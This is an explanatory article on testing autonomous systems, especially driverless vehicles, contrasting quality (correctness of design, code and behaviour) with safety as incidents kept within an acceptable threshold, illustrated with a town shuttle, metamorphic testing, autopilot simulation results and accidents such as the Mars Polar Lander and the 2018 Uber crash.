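# Quality and safety in testing autonomous systems, and the idea of an acceptable incident threshold

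## The two concerns and the terms used to discuss them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks in an unstructured environment without a person supervising each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example. Others include warehouse robots, inspection drones and AI agents that act through software. People who test these systems have two concerns, quality and safety.

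In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) describe quality as the correctness of the design, the code and the behaviour, and safety as keeping potential incidents "within an acceptable threshold".

Testers judge correctness by comparing what the system does with what its makers intended or specified. Safety depends instead on a threshold for incidents, which need not be zero. A driverless bus can therefore be safe by this definition even if it occasionally scrapes a kerb. It can also be unsafe despite never having hurt anyone, if only luck explains its record.

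### Where the distinction comes from

Song and colleagues wanted to know what people mean by "autonomous system", what makes such systems hard to test, and which methods testers use or propose. They did not aim to define safety. They searched five academic indexes for "testing of autonomous systems" and followed up references, ending with 45 papers and book chapters. In April 2020 they held a focus group over Zoom with eight people invited through a network of testers in southern Sweden. The eight included a health care manager and a test specialist, but also a professor, a senior researcher and two doctoral candidates, so the label "industry" only partly fits the group. They then held four interviews with five practitioners from the automotive, mobility and manufacturing sectors.

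Song and colleagues used thematic coding: they marked the important passages, gave each a short label (a "code"), and grouped the labels into themes. The papers yielded 84 codes, the focus group 37 and the interviews 62. They then merged the three sets into one map of the field and traced the difficulties of testing to quality and safety.

A study of this kind can show how people in a field sort their problems and what words they use, but not whether the sorting is right or complete. Song and colleagues approached people they could easily reach and do not claim to have covered every industry, and five interviewees are too few to show how common a view is. The researchers also give no citation or participant quotation for their definitions of quality and safety, so the definitions are best read as their own summary of what they had read and heard.

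The Lund study places safety alongside quality, but ISO/IEC 25010:2023, an international standard for software quality, includes safety as one of nine quality characteristics, with reliability, security, maintainability and others. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop with 30 participants, starts from this standard and argues that autonomous systems need further quality characteristics, among them privacy, robustness and transparency.

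Both arrangements are classification schemes, so no experiment could show which is correct. The Lund arrangement has a practical advantage for anyone interested in thresholds, because it separates checking a system against a specification from checking its incidents against a threshold, and testers use different tools for each.

### Four sources of difficulty

According to the Lund study, neither concern was close to being resolved in 2021. The researchers attributed this to an unpredictable environment, complexity, access to data, and missing standards.

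A system that works in the open will meet conditions its designers did not foresee. A satellite, for example, has to cope for years with whatever happens in space, and no engineer can go up to help. There are too many possible combinations of conditions for any test programme to cover. If the system keeps learning after release, the same input may later produce a different result, which makes earlier tests less useful. According to the interviewees and some of the papers, millions of kilometres of test driving could in principle give a statistical guarantee for a car. But that much driving in real traffic is too expensive to do within a few years, and rare errors could still go undetected.

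Complexity makes this worse. An autonomous vehicle consists of many control units and electronic parts, each a system in its own right. If it uses deep learning (software that extracts its own rules from examples), its behaviour depends on the data as well as the code, so the old methods of reading the code and testing it piece by piece are not enough. The vehicle's surroundings are also complex, and engineers struggle to record a crash or near-crash well enough to replay it. Song and colleagues mention a man who put 99 mobile phones in a child's cart and made Google Maps register a traffic jam that did not exist, an error that could happen without any fault in the code.

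The third problem is data, mostly because it is costly to collect, label and check them, understand how they are distributed, and sometimes generate artificial data to fill gaps. One interviewee added that organisations were struggling over who owned the data.

The complaint about standards was that testers had no settled answers to basic questions. They did not know which quality criteria and safety performance to adopt, how to retest a system that changes during the tests, or what to use as a test oracle, meaning the basis for judging whether an observed result is right or wrong. Standards for conventional vehicle electronics existed, but none specified what testing a fully autonomous system required. An interviewee from the car industry said the industry was not yet ready to write such guidelines.

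That gap has since narrowed for road vehicles. *Road vehicles* (2025), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization, has separate clauses on how much risk to accept and on how to test. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these require manufacturers to demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk. The gap has not closed, because the drafts of those regulations relied more on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument for safety and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A co-chair of the drafting group described the drafts this way to the forum in March 2026, according to the session notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

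The list of four is one of several ways to divide the problem. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries and identified 13 challenges in four new groups: whether the test situations are adequate, whether simulation matches reality, whether the tests run properly, and whether the evidence suffices for a decision. They also cite an earlier interview study by Beringhoff and colleagues that counted 31 challenges. The number depends on how finely researchers divide the problem. The difficulty of anticipating rare situations and the lack of agreed criteria for passing recur from 2021 to 2026, but the 2021 and 2026 studies share a lead author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

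### The basic terms, applied to a town shuttle

Suppose a town runs a small electric shuttle on a fixed loop between the railway station, the hospital and the market square. It carries eight passengers at up to 20 km/h. It has no driver. An operator in an office can talk to the passengers but does not steer.

The shuttle is an autonomous system because it decides for itself when to stop, wait and go, in streets that nobody has cleared for it. Some participants in the Lund study held that a truly autonomous system must also develop its own behaviour from experience. Others accepted a system that follows rules, as long as it handles its situations unaided. The wider usage is more convenient here because a town wants to know whether its shuttle will run someone over, regardless of whether the shuttle learns from experience or follows rules.

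Harm means injury or death and, in wider definitions, damage to property or other interests. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and may exist for years without harming anyone. The shuttle has many hazards, including a heavy body moving past a bus stop, a door that can close on a hand, and a camera that low sun can blind.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Farrell and colleagues use the simplest combination and multiply the two:

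risk = probability × severity

The formula is convenient, but it depends on an unstated judgement about how severe each harm is. If the town scores a bruise as 1 and a death as 10,000, one bruised passenger a month carries the same risk as one death every 10,000 months, or roughly every 830 years. A different score for a death would change that equivalence. The formula doesn't determine which scores the town should use, or whether fewer bruises should ever offset a death.

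An incident is an unwanted event in operation, whether or not it causes harm, such as the shuttle stopping just short of a cyclist. An accident is an incident that causes harm, such as the shuttle knocking the cyclist down and breaking her wrist. Scraping a bollard is an accident only for people who count property damage as harm. An incident threshold is the highest frequency of a given kind of incident that people accept, measured per hour, mile or task. For the shuttle, it might be one passenger fall in so many thousand hours of service.

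Safety is then the state in which the risk of harm is no higher than a level that people have judged acceptable. Computer scientists who prove properties of programs mathematically use the word more strictly. In the list of properties that Farrell and colleagues give, safety means that something bad never happens, which leaves no room for an acceptable level of risk. Its counterpart, liveness, means that something good will eventually happen. Considering the two together is useful because a shuttle that stays in its garage satisfies the strict definition of safety almost perfectly but never gets anyone to the hospital. The town wants both, but once the shuttle leaves the garage, it is very hard to promise that nothing bad will ever happen.

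Operating conditions are the roads, places, speeds, weather and uses for which a system's makers designed it. The driving industry calls them the operational design domain. Song, Engström and Runeson (2023), in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, mention weather, time of day, country or region, type of road and speed limits as typical characteristics. The shuttle's operating conditions might be this loop, in daylight and without snow, at no more than 20 km/h. Farrell and colleagues point out that most autonomous systems now in use work within such limits, and that the limits are often a deliberate choice that makes the system feasible and safe to deploy. They also restrict how widely an incident rate applies, so a rate measured on dry summer days is weak evidence of the rate on a January evening.

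Testers work with scenarios within the operating conditions. A scenario is a sequence of scenes with a road layout, other road users and their actions. For example, a van parks by the market, and a child runs out from behind it. A critical scenario is one with a risk of harm. Even one short loop has endless possible scenarios, so testers have to choose which ones to test.

Verification means checking whether the makers built the system as specified, while validation means checking whether it is fit for its intended use. Verification therefore needs a specification. Farrell and colleagues describe a common form, which states what the system guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For example, the shuttle could be specified to stop within eight metres of detecting a pedestrian, assuming a dry road and a speed of 20 km/h. Engineers can verify this by measuring the stopping distance a few hundred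 times on a test track.

If the same shuttle ran in the market square and detected pigeons as small pedestrians, it would brake hard for each one, and standing passengers would fall over. As long as it always stopped within eight metres, it would meet the specification and pass verification. It would still fail validation, because whoever wrote the specification did not consider pigeons or standing passengers.

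Verification and validation both apply to quality and safety. For example, engineers verify the braking distance, which is a safety requirement. A shuttle that reaches the hospital after visiting hours fails validation because of a quality problem, even though it endangers no one.

### What "an acceptable threshold" leaves undecided

With the terms in place, the Lund definition of safety turns out to need four further decisions before the town could use it.

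The town must decide what counts as an incident. The shuttle's log for a month might contain no injuries, one scraped bollard, six near misses and forty hard stops. The monthly total is 0 if the town counts only injuries, 1 if it also counts property damage, 7 if it adds near misses and 47 if it adds hard stops, so the same threshold can be easy or impossible to meet.

The term "acceptable" also doesn't specify who must accept the risk, and the people involved have different things at stake. The manufacturer wants to sell shuttles, the council answers to voters, the insurer pays for accidents, and the pedestrian in the market square bears some of the risk without riding the shuttle. A system analyst in Sweden, interviewed by Song, Gao and colleagues, said that setting the acceptable level for a whole system is difficult and may take ethical, legal and organisational judgement as well as engineering.

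An obvious basis for the incident threshold is the record of human bus drivers on the same loop, but there are others. The managing director of a small Japanese company told the same researchers that he treats official certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher reference, so a shuttle could meet the first standard but not the second.

Even with a numerical threshold, the town needs a way to tell whether the shuttle meets it, because a first year with few or no incidents could be due to luck. Companies in the 2026 interviews used mileage targets, coverage measures, requirements set in advance and, where the boundary was unclear, their engineers' experience. The Swedish analyst stressed how hard it is to tell when there is enough road data to call a system mature. None of the nine experts reported a generally effective way to decide when a vehicle is safe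 enough.

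## Quality: is the system's design, code and behaviour correct?

Testers check each of the three objects in the Lund definition against something different. They compare the design with the system's intended use, the code with the design, and the behaviour with what the system should do in a given situation. The last comparison is the hardest because, for most situations, nobody has written down what the system should do.

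### Checking the design against the intended use

Testers can review the requirements before there is anything to run. They look for requirements that contradict each other, that nobody could measure, or that are missing. Missing requirements are harder to find because there is no text to check.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper gives an example involving potholes. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, covers deviations from a description of what the vehicle is meant to do. If that description doesn't require the car to slow down on a bad surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not deviated from it. Engineers who follow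 the standard will then write no requirement about potholes and build nothing to handle them. Another standard, ISO 21448, also covers whether the intended function itself is safe.

Engineers can also write requirements in a form that software can analyse. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing debris from orbit. After the arm's software had been written, a team wrote 20 requirements for it, such as where to grip an object and how much force to apply. They used a restricted form of English with exact rules about time, which makes vague wording harder. For example, "the gripper shall stop on contact" needs a time limit before a program can check it. But a precise requirement can still be the wrong one, and no notation would have helped the shuttle's designers anticipate the pigeons in the market square.

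### Checking the code against the design

Programmers test code in pieces of increasing size. A unit test runs a single function, such as the one that decides whether the shuttle's door may open. A component test runs the whole door controller, with its motor and obstruction sensor. An integration test connects the door controller to the rest of the vehicle, and may reveal that the drive unit sends speed in kilometres per hour while the door controller reads it as metres per second, even though both passed their own tests.

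Coverage measures show how much of the program the tests have run. Suppose the door function first sets its answer to "open", then changes it to "closed" if the shuttle is moving. A single test with a moving shuttle executes every instruction, so instruction coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because no test uses a stationary shuttle. Path coverage is stricter and counts every route through the program. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row produce 2²⁰ routes, or just over a million, so full path coverage is infeasible for most programs.

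High coverage doesn't show that code is correct, since a test may execute a faulty line without exposing the fault. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because it shows which parts of the code the tests haven't run.

### Why this fails for trained components

Now suppose the shuttle steers with a neural network such as *DAVE-2*, a small network that turns a camera image into a steering command. In the version used in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), one layer rescales the image, five pick out patterns in it, and three combine the results. Every image passes through all nine layers, so one photograph of an empty car park executes practically every line of the network's code, and a coverage tool will report close to 100%.

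If engineers retrain the network on different pictures, the shuttle steers differently even though the code stays the same. Training changes the network's parameters, which are numbers, and the program contains no explanation of what each one is for. A unit test can confirm that the program multiplies these numbers correctly, but it can't isolate the recognition of children, because the network may have no separate part that does this.

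*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues that AI systems have no counterpart to line and branch coverage, and that tests can refute a claim about a neural network but never prove it. Tests can't prove ordinary code free of faults either, but engineers can use mathematical proof instead. Sifakis overstates the contrast a little, since Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose engineers applied verification techniques to the networks that interpret its sonar. That work is still far from proving that a car will recognise every pedestrian.

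Testers can examine a modular driving system one part at a time, because separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route. An end-to-end system is harder to test because a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions, leaving few separate components for testers to examine.

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at an unnamed, long-established carmaker. Four of the practitioners drew up 12 open questions about testing, and five rated them on a five-point scale. Two questions shared the top score of 4.4: how the choice between modular and end-to-end design affects testing, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. How to adapt unit tests scored 4.0. Five raters at one company can't represent the industry, but the literature search that followed also suggests that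 these questions remain open. The researchers kept 16 of 1,230 papers on the first question. All 16 were about generating difficult driving scenarios, and none offered a replacement for the unit test. The researchers kept one of 159 papers on completeness.

One of the 12 questions concerned the training data. The practitioners reasoned that data now serve as a requirement, so testers should check the data's quality as they would check a requirement. Testers can also measure coverage of situations instead of code. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) divides this coverage into a static part, such as the road layout, and a dynamic part, how everything moves. Covering even the static part takes planning. The ten maps built into Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain two roundabouts in total, so a tester who picks routes at random will rarely visit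 one. The carmaker's practitioners already worked with this kind of coverage but had no settled way to measure it, set a target, or say what reaching the target would prove about safety.

### Checking behaviour, and the oracle problem

Testers observe behaviour in simulation, on closed test tracks and on public roads. In a simulator, they can repeat a scenario such as a child running out from behind a van in fog a thousand times without endangering anyone, but the sensors and physics are approximations. Test tracks use a real vehicle, but testers can stage only a limited range of events. On public roads, the vehicle and its surroundings are real, but testers control almost nothing, so a rare situation may not occur for months.

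The debris-removal team used both a simulator and a physical testbed. They also added monitors, programs that watch a running system and report when it breaks a requirement. The monitors caught faults the team had deliberately introduced. But the limits of real hardware exposed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation.

Wherever the test takes place, someone must decide whether the observed result is right. This is easy for the door function, because its design specifies the correct output for every input. On a busy street, nobody can state the one correct steering angle at each moment, and several may be acceptable. An expert could judge ten recorded scenes but not a hundred thousand. Testers call a means of deciding whether a result is right a test oracle, and the lack of a usable one the oracle problem.

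A partial solution is to look for outcomes that are almost always wrong. Li and colleagues describe oracles that give a pass or fail for each property, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic rules. Even traffic rules can be hard to check. Judging who had right of way at a junction, for example, requires data on what each lane and sign means, which simulators such as Carla often don't make available to other programs. Most test methods therefore check only simple traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light, or none.

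An oracle that checks only for collisions also passes vehicles that drive far too cautiously. Li and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that always yields at an empty intersection, which would pass a safety test while holding up traffic. They conclude that safety does not imply correctness.

### A metamorphic test, step by step

Metamorphic testing compares two results with each other, so it can be used when the correct answer is unknown. The tester changes a scene in a way whose effect on correct behaviour is known, then checks whether the system's behaviour changed accordingly. The expected connection between the two results is called a metamorphic relation.

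Suppose the shuttle approaches a zebra crossing on a dry afternoon as a woman is about to step off the kerb. The tester records whether the shuttle yields, then runs the same scene again with rain added. The relation is that rain should not change whether the shuttle yields.

| In the dry | In the rain | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | Yields | Pass |
| Yields | Drives on | Fail |
| Drives on | Yields | Fail |
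| Drives on | Drives on | Pass, although the shuttle was wrong twice |

If the two decisions differ, at least one is wrong. The tester can tell this without specifying how hard the shuttle should brake or where it should stop. But the method detects only inconsistency, so a shuttle that doesn't respond to pedestrians in any weather will pass, as the last row shows.

The tester must also choose the relation carefully. Braking distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration. At 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, a shuttle that can brake at 4 m/s² in the dry and 2 m/s² in the wet needs 3.9 metres to stop on a dry road and 7.7 on a wet one. A correct shuttle should start to brake earlier in the rain. A test that required identical braking in both conditions would wrongly fail it, so the relation must cover the decision to yield and not the whole manoeuvre.

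Some relations require the vehicle's behaviour to change. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes the relation that a vehicle should slow down when day turns to night. It also includes relations that require behaviour to stay the same. For example, a vehicle steering to avoid an obstacle should steer the same way when the tester adds other road users. *AutoMT* (2025), a system that uses language models to automate such tests, stores each relation with a road type, a manipulation of the scene and the vehicle's expected behaviour. For the shuttle, these would be a pedestrian crossing, added rain and still yielding.

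The altered scene has to be believable as well. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes using an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to alter driving images. The researchers kept the strength of the alteration low, at 0.2, and instructed the generator to avoid distorted or cartoonish results. These precautions matter because if the generator hides a pedestrian when it adds rain, the correct answer changes, and the resulting failure reflects a flaw in the test, not in the driving system.

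Li and colleagues found inconsistencies of this kind in existing autopilots. In a simulated merge, a car driven by LMDrive, an end-to-end system, pulled out ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres, the car waited for both, although the second vehicle gave it no new reason to wait. The same group had earlier found that some autopilots pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole scene on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged.

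### Which tests of driving systems are informative

Li and colleagues judge test methods by their effectiveness and validity. An effective method finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively. A valid method gives results that reflect what the vehicle can do, so it avoids false rejection and false acceptance.

False rejection occurs when a test is impossible to pass. Many methods search for dangerous scenarios by steering simulated vehicles into the path of the car under test, and the resulting crash may not be evidence of a fault in that car. Li and colleagues, who collected figures from several analyses of such methods, report that other vehicles were responsible for 151 of the 192 crashes that the tool AV-Fuzzer produced, and for all 1,109 crashes in a test that gave them random starting positions and constant speeds.

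False acceptance occurs when a car passes a test by luck. Suppose two cars approach a merge at equal speed, and they can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, they will miss each other even if neither driver looks. A test with random starting distances will often record such a case as a success. Li and colleagues object to counting incidents per mile for the same reason, because a car can follow another along a motorway for hours without facing a conflict.

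Their remedy is to calculate the hardest test that the car could still pass. The car must give way at a junction or merge. Another vehicle approaches on the priority road at the speed limit, and a third stands still beyond the point where the routes meet. The car can wait, or it can go if both gaps are large enough. The smallest safe gaps are:

gap to the approaching vehicle = time the car needs to reach the meeting point × speed limit

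gap to the stationary vehicle = braking distance from the speed the car has reached by then

If the car needs 3 seconds and the speed limit is 14 metres per second, the approaching vehicle must be at least 42 metres away for the car to go safely. The car should wait if the vehicle is closer, and the test becomes steadily easier as the distance increases beyond 42 metres.

This method removes unfair tests, but it assumes that other road users obey the rules, and on a real street some don't. A town would still want to know how its shuttle responds to a driver who runs a stop sign, even if the resulting crash would not be the shuttle's fault.

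Li and colleagues also used the calculation to examine an assumption behind most difficult-scenario testing, that a vehicle that copes with the hardest case will cope with easier ones. They call an autopilot "rational" if this holds. They tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation, four modular and four end-to-end, on merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. Five of the eight, including all four end-to-end systems, passed a hard test but crashed or broke a rule in an easier version of it. These failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the tests in the scenarios where they occurred.

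The most common failures occurred close to the limit, where a car pulled out when it should have waited. At intersections with yield signs, Transfuser, an end-to-end system, did this in 71.5% of tests. The three autopilots that behaved consistently did not necessarily drive well. One of them, LGSVL, failed at traffic lights from every starting state tested.

A second assumption proved less reliable: that a car which brakes safely from 30 metres per second, passing through 27.5 as it slows, will also brake safely when it starts at 27.5. Apollo, a modular autopilot, needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 than when it reached that speed while already braking. Seven of the eight autopilots showed this kind of inconsistency in braking, and all eight showed it in acceleration. Coverage depends on counting situations as tested, but here a passed test did not show that an autopilot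 would be safe if it started from a situation that occurred during that test.

These results come from simulations of open autopilots, and commercial robotaxis may do better. Still, eight systems are enough to show that testers can't take either assumption for granted. In 2026, Sifakis concluded that the results call into question worst-case testing of AI agents in general. He inferred this from the eight driving programs and reported no new driving tests. He also co-authored the earlier study, so he is not an independent check on it. He further argued that simulated mileage has no technical value as a measure unless the manufacturer explains how it corresponds to real mileage.

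The practitioners in the study by Song, Nouri and colleagues viewed tests at the limit more favourably. They considered Li and Sifakis's method highly valuable because differences in performance are clearest near the edge of what is safe. The two views are compatible. Tests at the limit are good at finding faults, but passing them is not a substitute for running easier tests.

### How correctness becomes a rate

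Werling and colleagues describe a requirement that a car, to avoid hitting people, must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the direction of travel. No current perception system can do this with certainty, and engineers who test for long enough will always find violations. A programmer can repair code that fails a unit test so that the same input then gives the right result, but engineers who improve a detector can't be sure how it will perform in the next new combination of conditions. Werling and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to automated driving, because engineers following the standard are expected to resolve every error they find.

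It is then useful to measure how often the detector is right. If it breaks the requirement in 40 of 10,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, its failure rate is 0.4%. The original requirement doesn't include a tolerated failure rate, so someone has to add one before anyone can judge whether 0.4% is good enough. If the limit is one in 1,000 encounters (0.1%) under the stated operating conditions, this detector fails.

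They also have to decide whether to count errors by image or by encounter. A camera that takes ten images a second records 50 images of a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds. If the detector is wrong in 1% of images, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the detector makes at least one error in about 39% of encounters. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. The carmaker's practitioners had seen pedestrians go partly or wholly undetected because their clothes blended into the background, and a detector that misses a grey coat in one image will probably miss it in the next.

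Werling and colleagues suggest a tolerated failure rate for a simpler system, which keeps a car in its lane while a human supervises. Engineers limit the steering force because the driver could not correct a violent pull. Since the driver can correct a gentle drift, the engineers might accept an illustrative rate of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours and demonstrate it in road tests. The tolerated rate would have to be much lower without a driver ready to take over. Li and colleagues want irrefutable safety guarantees, but they also express the reliability that driving systems need as a rate, on the order of one failure per 100 million hours.

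Quality testing therefore needs a tolerated failure rate, at least for trained components. This rate covers wrong outputs, whereas an incident threshold covers unwanted events in the world. The shuttle might misjudge the position of a man on the pavement by 1.5 metres a hundred times a day without an incident, because it was never going to drive near him. And if a cyclist rides into the back of the shuttle while it waits correctly at the crossing, the town has to record an incident even though none of the shuttle's outputs were wrong.

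## Safety: why it is a separate concern from correctness

Safety differs from a low rate of wrong outputs because it depends partly on what society considers acceptable. Car engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the explanation in ISO 26262 that a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Those concepts are not in the design or the code, so even a perfect check of both would not settle whether a vehicle is safe.

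### No risk, or little enough risk

People also disagree about whether safety allows any risk at all. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, which allows no risk, from a relative one, which allows risk up to an accepted level. Everyday language leans towards the absolute notion. The Cambridge Dictionary, for example, defines safety as a state of not being in danger or at risk. Engineers use the relative notion because complex machines sometimes fail.

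A vehicle cautious enough to rule out all harm would hardly move in traffic. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers must balance safety against mobility, and that they can reduce the remaining risk but never eliminate it.

The laws that Nolte and colleagues compared handle this with varying success. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels safely if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard", which is a relative test. Under the United Nations and European Union rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than it would be with a competent and careful human driver. The UN rules also allow for some collisions that cannot be prevented.

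Germany's regulation on driverless vehicles mixes absolute and relative standards of safety. One clause forbids operation that endangers life and limb, and another withdraws the permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Read literally, these clauses would ban every vehicle. A third clause allows operation that doesn't significantly endanger people beyond the general risk of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues argue that the contradiction leaves manufacturers unsure what the law requires. Their argument rests on the wording, and they give no example of an authority refusing a permit because of it, so the practical effect may be smaller than the text suggests.

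No amount of testing can show that the shuttle will never hurt anyone, but a relative safety requirement at least gives testers a level to compare their results with.

### How a wrong output becomes harm

Nolte and colleagues describe a chain of events that explains why correctness and safety can diverge. A fault or a weakness in the design makes the vehicle behave hazardously, for example by braking too late. This endangers someone only if a person is in the way, and causes harm only if nobody averts it. In simplified form, and assuming that the three factors are independent:

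frequency of harm = frequency of hazardous behaviour × share of time someone is exposed × chance that nobody averts the harm

Suppose the shuttle brakes too late once in 1,000 hours. Someone is crossing in front of it 2% of the time, and half of these people jump clear. The shuttle then hits someone about once in 100,000 hours (0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00001 per hour). If the town reroutes it past a school, where someone is crossing 20% of the time, it hits someone about once in 10,000 hours. The software is as correct as before, but the risk is ten times higher. The town could also lower the risk without changing any code, for instance by putting up a fence.

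### Four combinations of correctness and safety

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct and safe | The shuttle yields at the crossing as specified, and its incidents stay below the town's threshold. |
| Correct but unsafe | The shuttle stops within eight metres for every pigeon, as specified, and passengers keep falling over. |
| Incorrect but safe | The empty shuttle brakes for a drifting plastic bag with nobody behind it. |
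| Incorrect and unsafe | A robotaxi tracks only the front half of an articulated bus and drives into the back half. |

Koopman and Widen list the bus crash among real robotaxi incidents. The robotaxi's software had detected both halves of the bus but ignored the back one.

"Correct" in the table means "as specified". If "correct" meant "as the makers intended", the pigeon case would move to another row, because nobody intended the passengers to fall. If the makers' intention were simply to harm nobody, all unsafe behaviour would be incorrect and the second row would be empty. But such an intention gives testers very little to check against, so they have to compare behaviour with something more specific, which may be incomplete.

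### Correct but unsafe: the Mars Polar Lander

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer in MIT's aeronautics department, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that neither safety nor reliability implies the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It is correctness measured over time, so her argument also applies to quality as the Lund study defines it. One of her examples is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxins into its surroundings.

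In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson also discusses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software was designed to shut them down as soon as a sensor reported a landing. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. In the most likely scenario, the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines when it began to use the sensor data at 40 metres, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

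In the book's account, no component failed. The false signal was normal for these legs, and the software did what its requirements specified. The designers had not considered how the legs and the engine software would interact.

Other accounts make the software look less correct. Leveson's own paper on spacecraft accidents mentions a requirement that the software protect against premature touchdown signals. Engineers knew about the false signals, but the requirements didn't describe them specifically, so the programmers made no provision for them. Graham Warwick, in FlightGlobal, quotes the official report's verdict of "inadequate software design and test". The tests missed the signals because the sensors were wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated the tests with the correct wiring.

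Even the sequence of events is inferred. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found compelling evidence of an early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it, and it could not rule out other causes, such as contact between the parachute and the lander. The case therefore illustrates well how parts that each work as specified can form an unsafe system, but it is a weaker example of a whole system that was correct but unsafe.

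Leveson writes in a *Communications of the ACM* column that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. She concludes that testing can't establish acceptable safety, since it can show only that software matches its requirements.

Two accidents in Leveson's spacecraft paper don't fit this claim well. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after programmers used English instead of metric units in a ground software file, and a Titan rocket left a satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant. Both look like implementation errors, although Leveson also found that nobody had properly defined the process for producing the rocket's constants. Her claim is also hard to apply to trained components, because nobody can write out their requirements in full.

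Leveson is just as sceptical of numerical safety estimates. She writes that in virtually every accident she studied, a probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. Most of the assessments she criticises combine failure rates for hardware parts, assume that the failures are independent, and leave out software logic and human decisions. This is a good reason to distrust a manufacturer's claim to meet a threshold if the claim is based on such a calculation, but less of a reason to distrust incident counts from public roads. Her evidence is also one-sided, because a study of accidents leaves out the systems whose assessments turned out to be right.

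### A pedestrian the design did not allow for

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

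The design did not cover something people do every day, so a tester who checked the car only against its design would have found no deviation on this point. To find the gap, the tester would have had to compare the design with what happens on an ordinary street. The crash isn't purely a case of "correct but unsafe", however, because the repeated misclassification was an error by any reasonable standard.

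The system also delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. A human operator was supposed to intervene, and the board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### When needless braking is harmless

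The false alarms that concerned Uber can make a vehicle brake for no reason. If the empty shuttle stops for a plastic bag on a deserted street, it loses a few seconds and nobody is in danger.

A car behind the shuttle changes this. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least:

safe gap = speed × reaction time of the driver behind

At 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 8.3 metres. A car ten metres behind the shuttle will therefore stop in time, but one six metres behind will hit it. Koopman and Widen list a higher risk of crashes from "phantom" braking among the problems autonomous vehicles can create for other road users, but they give no figures.

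"Incorrect but safe" therefore describes a single episode better than it describes a vehicle. Suppose the shuttle brakes needlessly 100 times a month, and a car is too close behind it during two of those stops. The other 98 are harmless, but we should still expect about two collisions a month unless the drivers behind react unusually fast. Those drivers should have kept a greater distance, but their being at fault doesn't reduce the number of collisions.

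Leveson discusses fail-safe systems, which engineers design so that a failure leaves them in a safe state. This can reduce reliability, since a machine that shuts down at the first sign of trouble completes fewer of its tasks. She also mentions human operators who acted incorrectly by the rules but prevented accidents, because the prescribed procedure was unsafe in the circumstances.

### Where car standards draw the line

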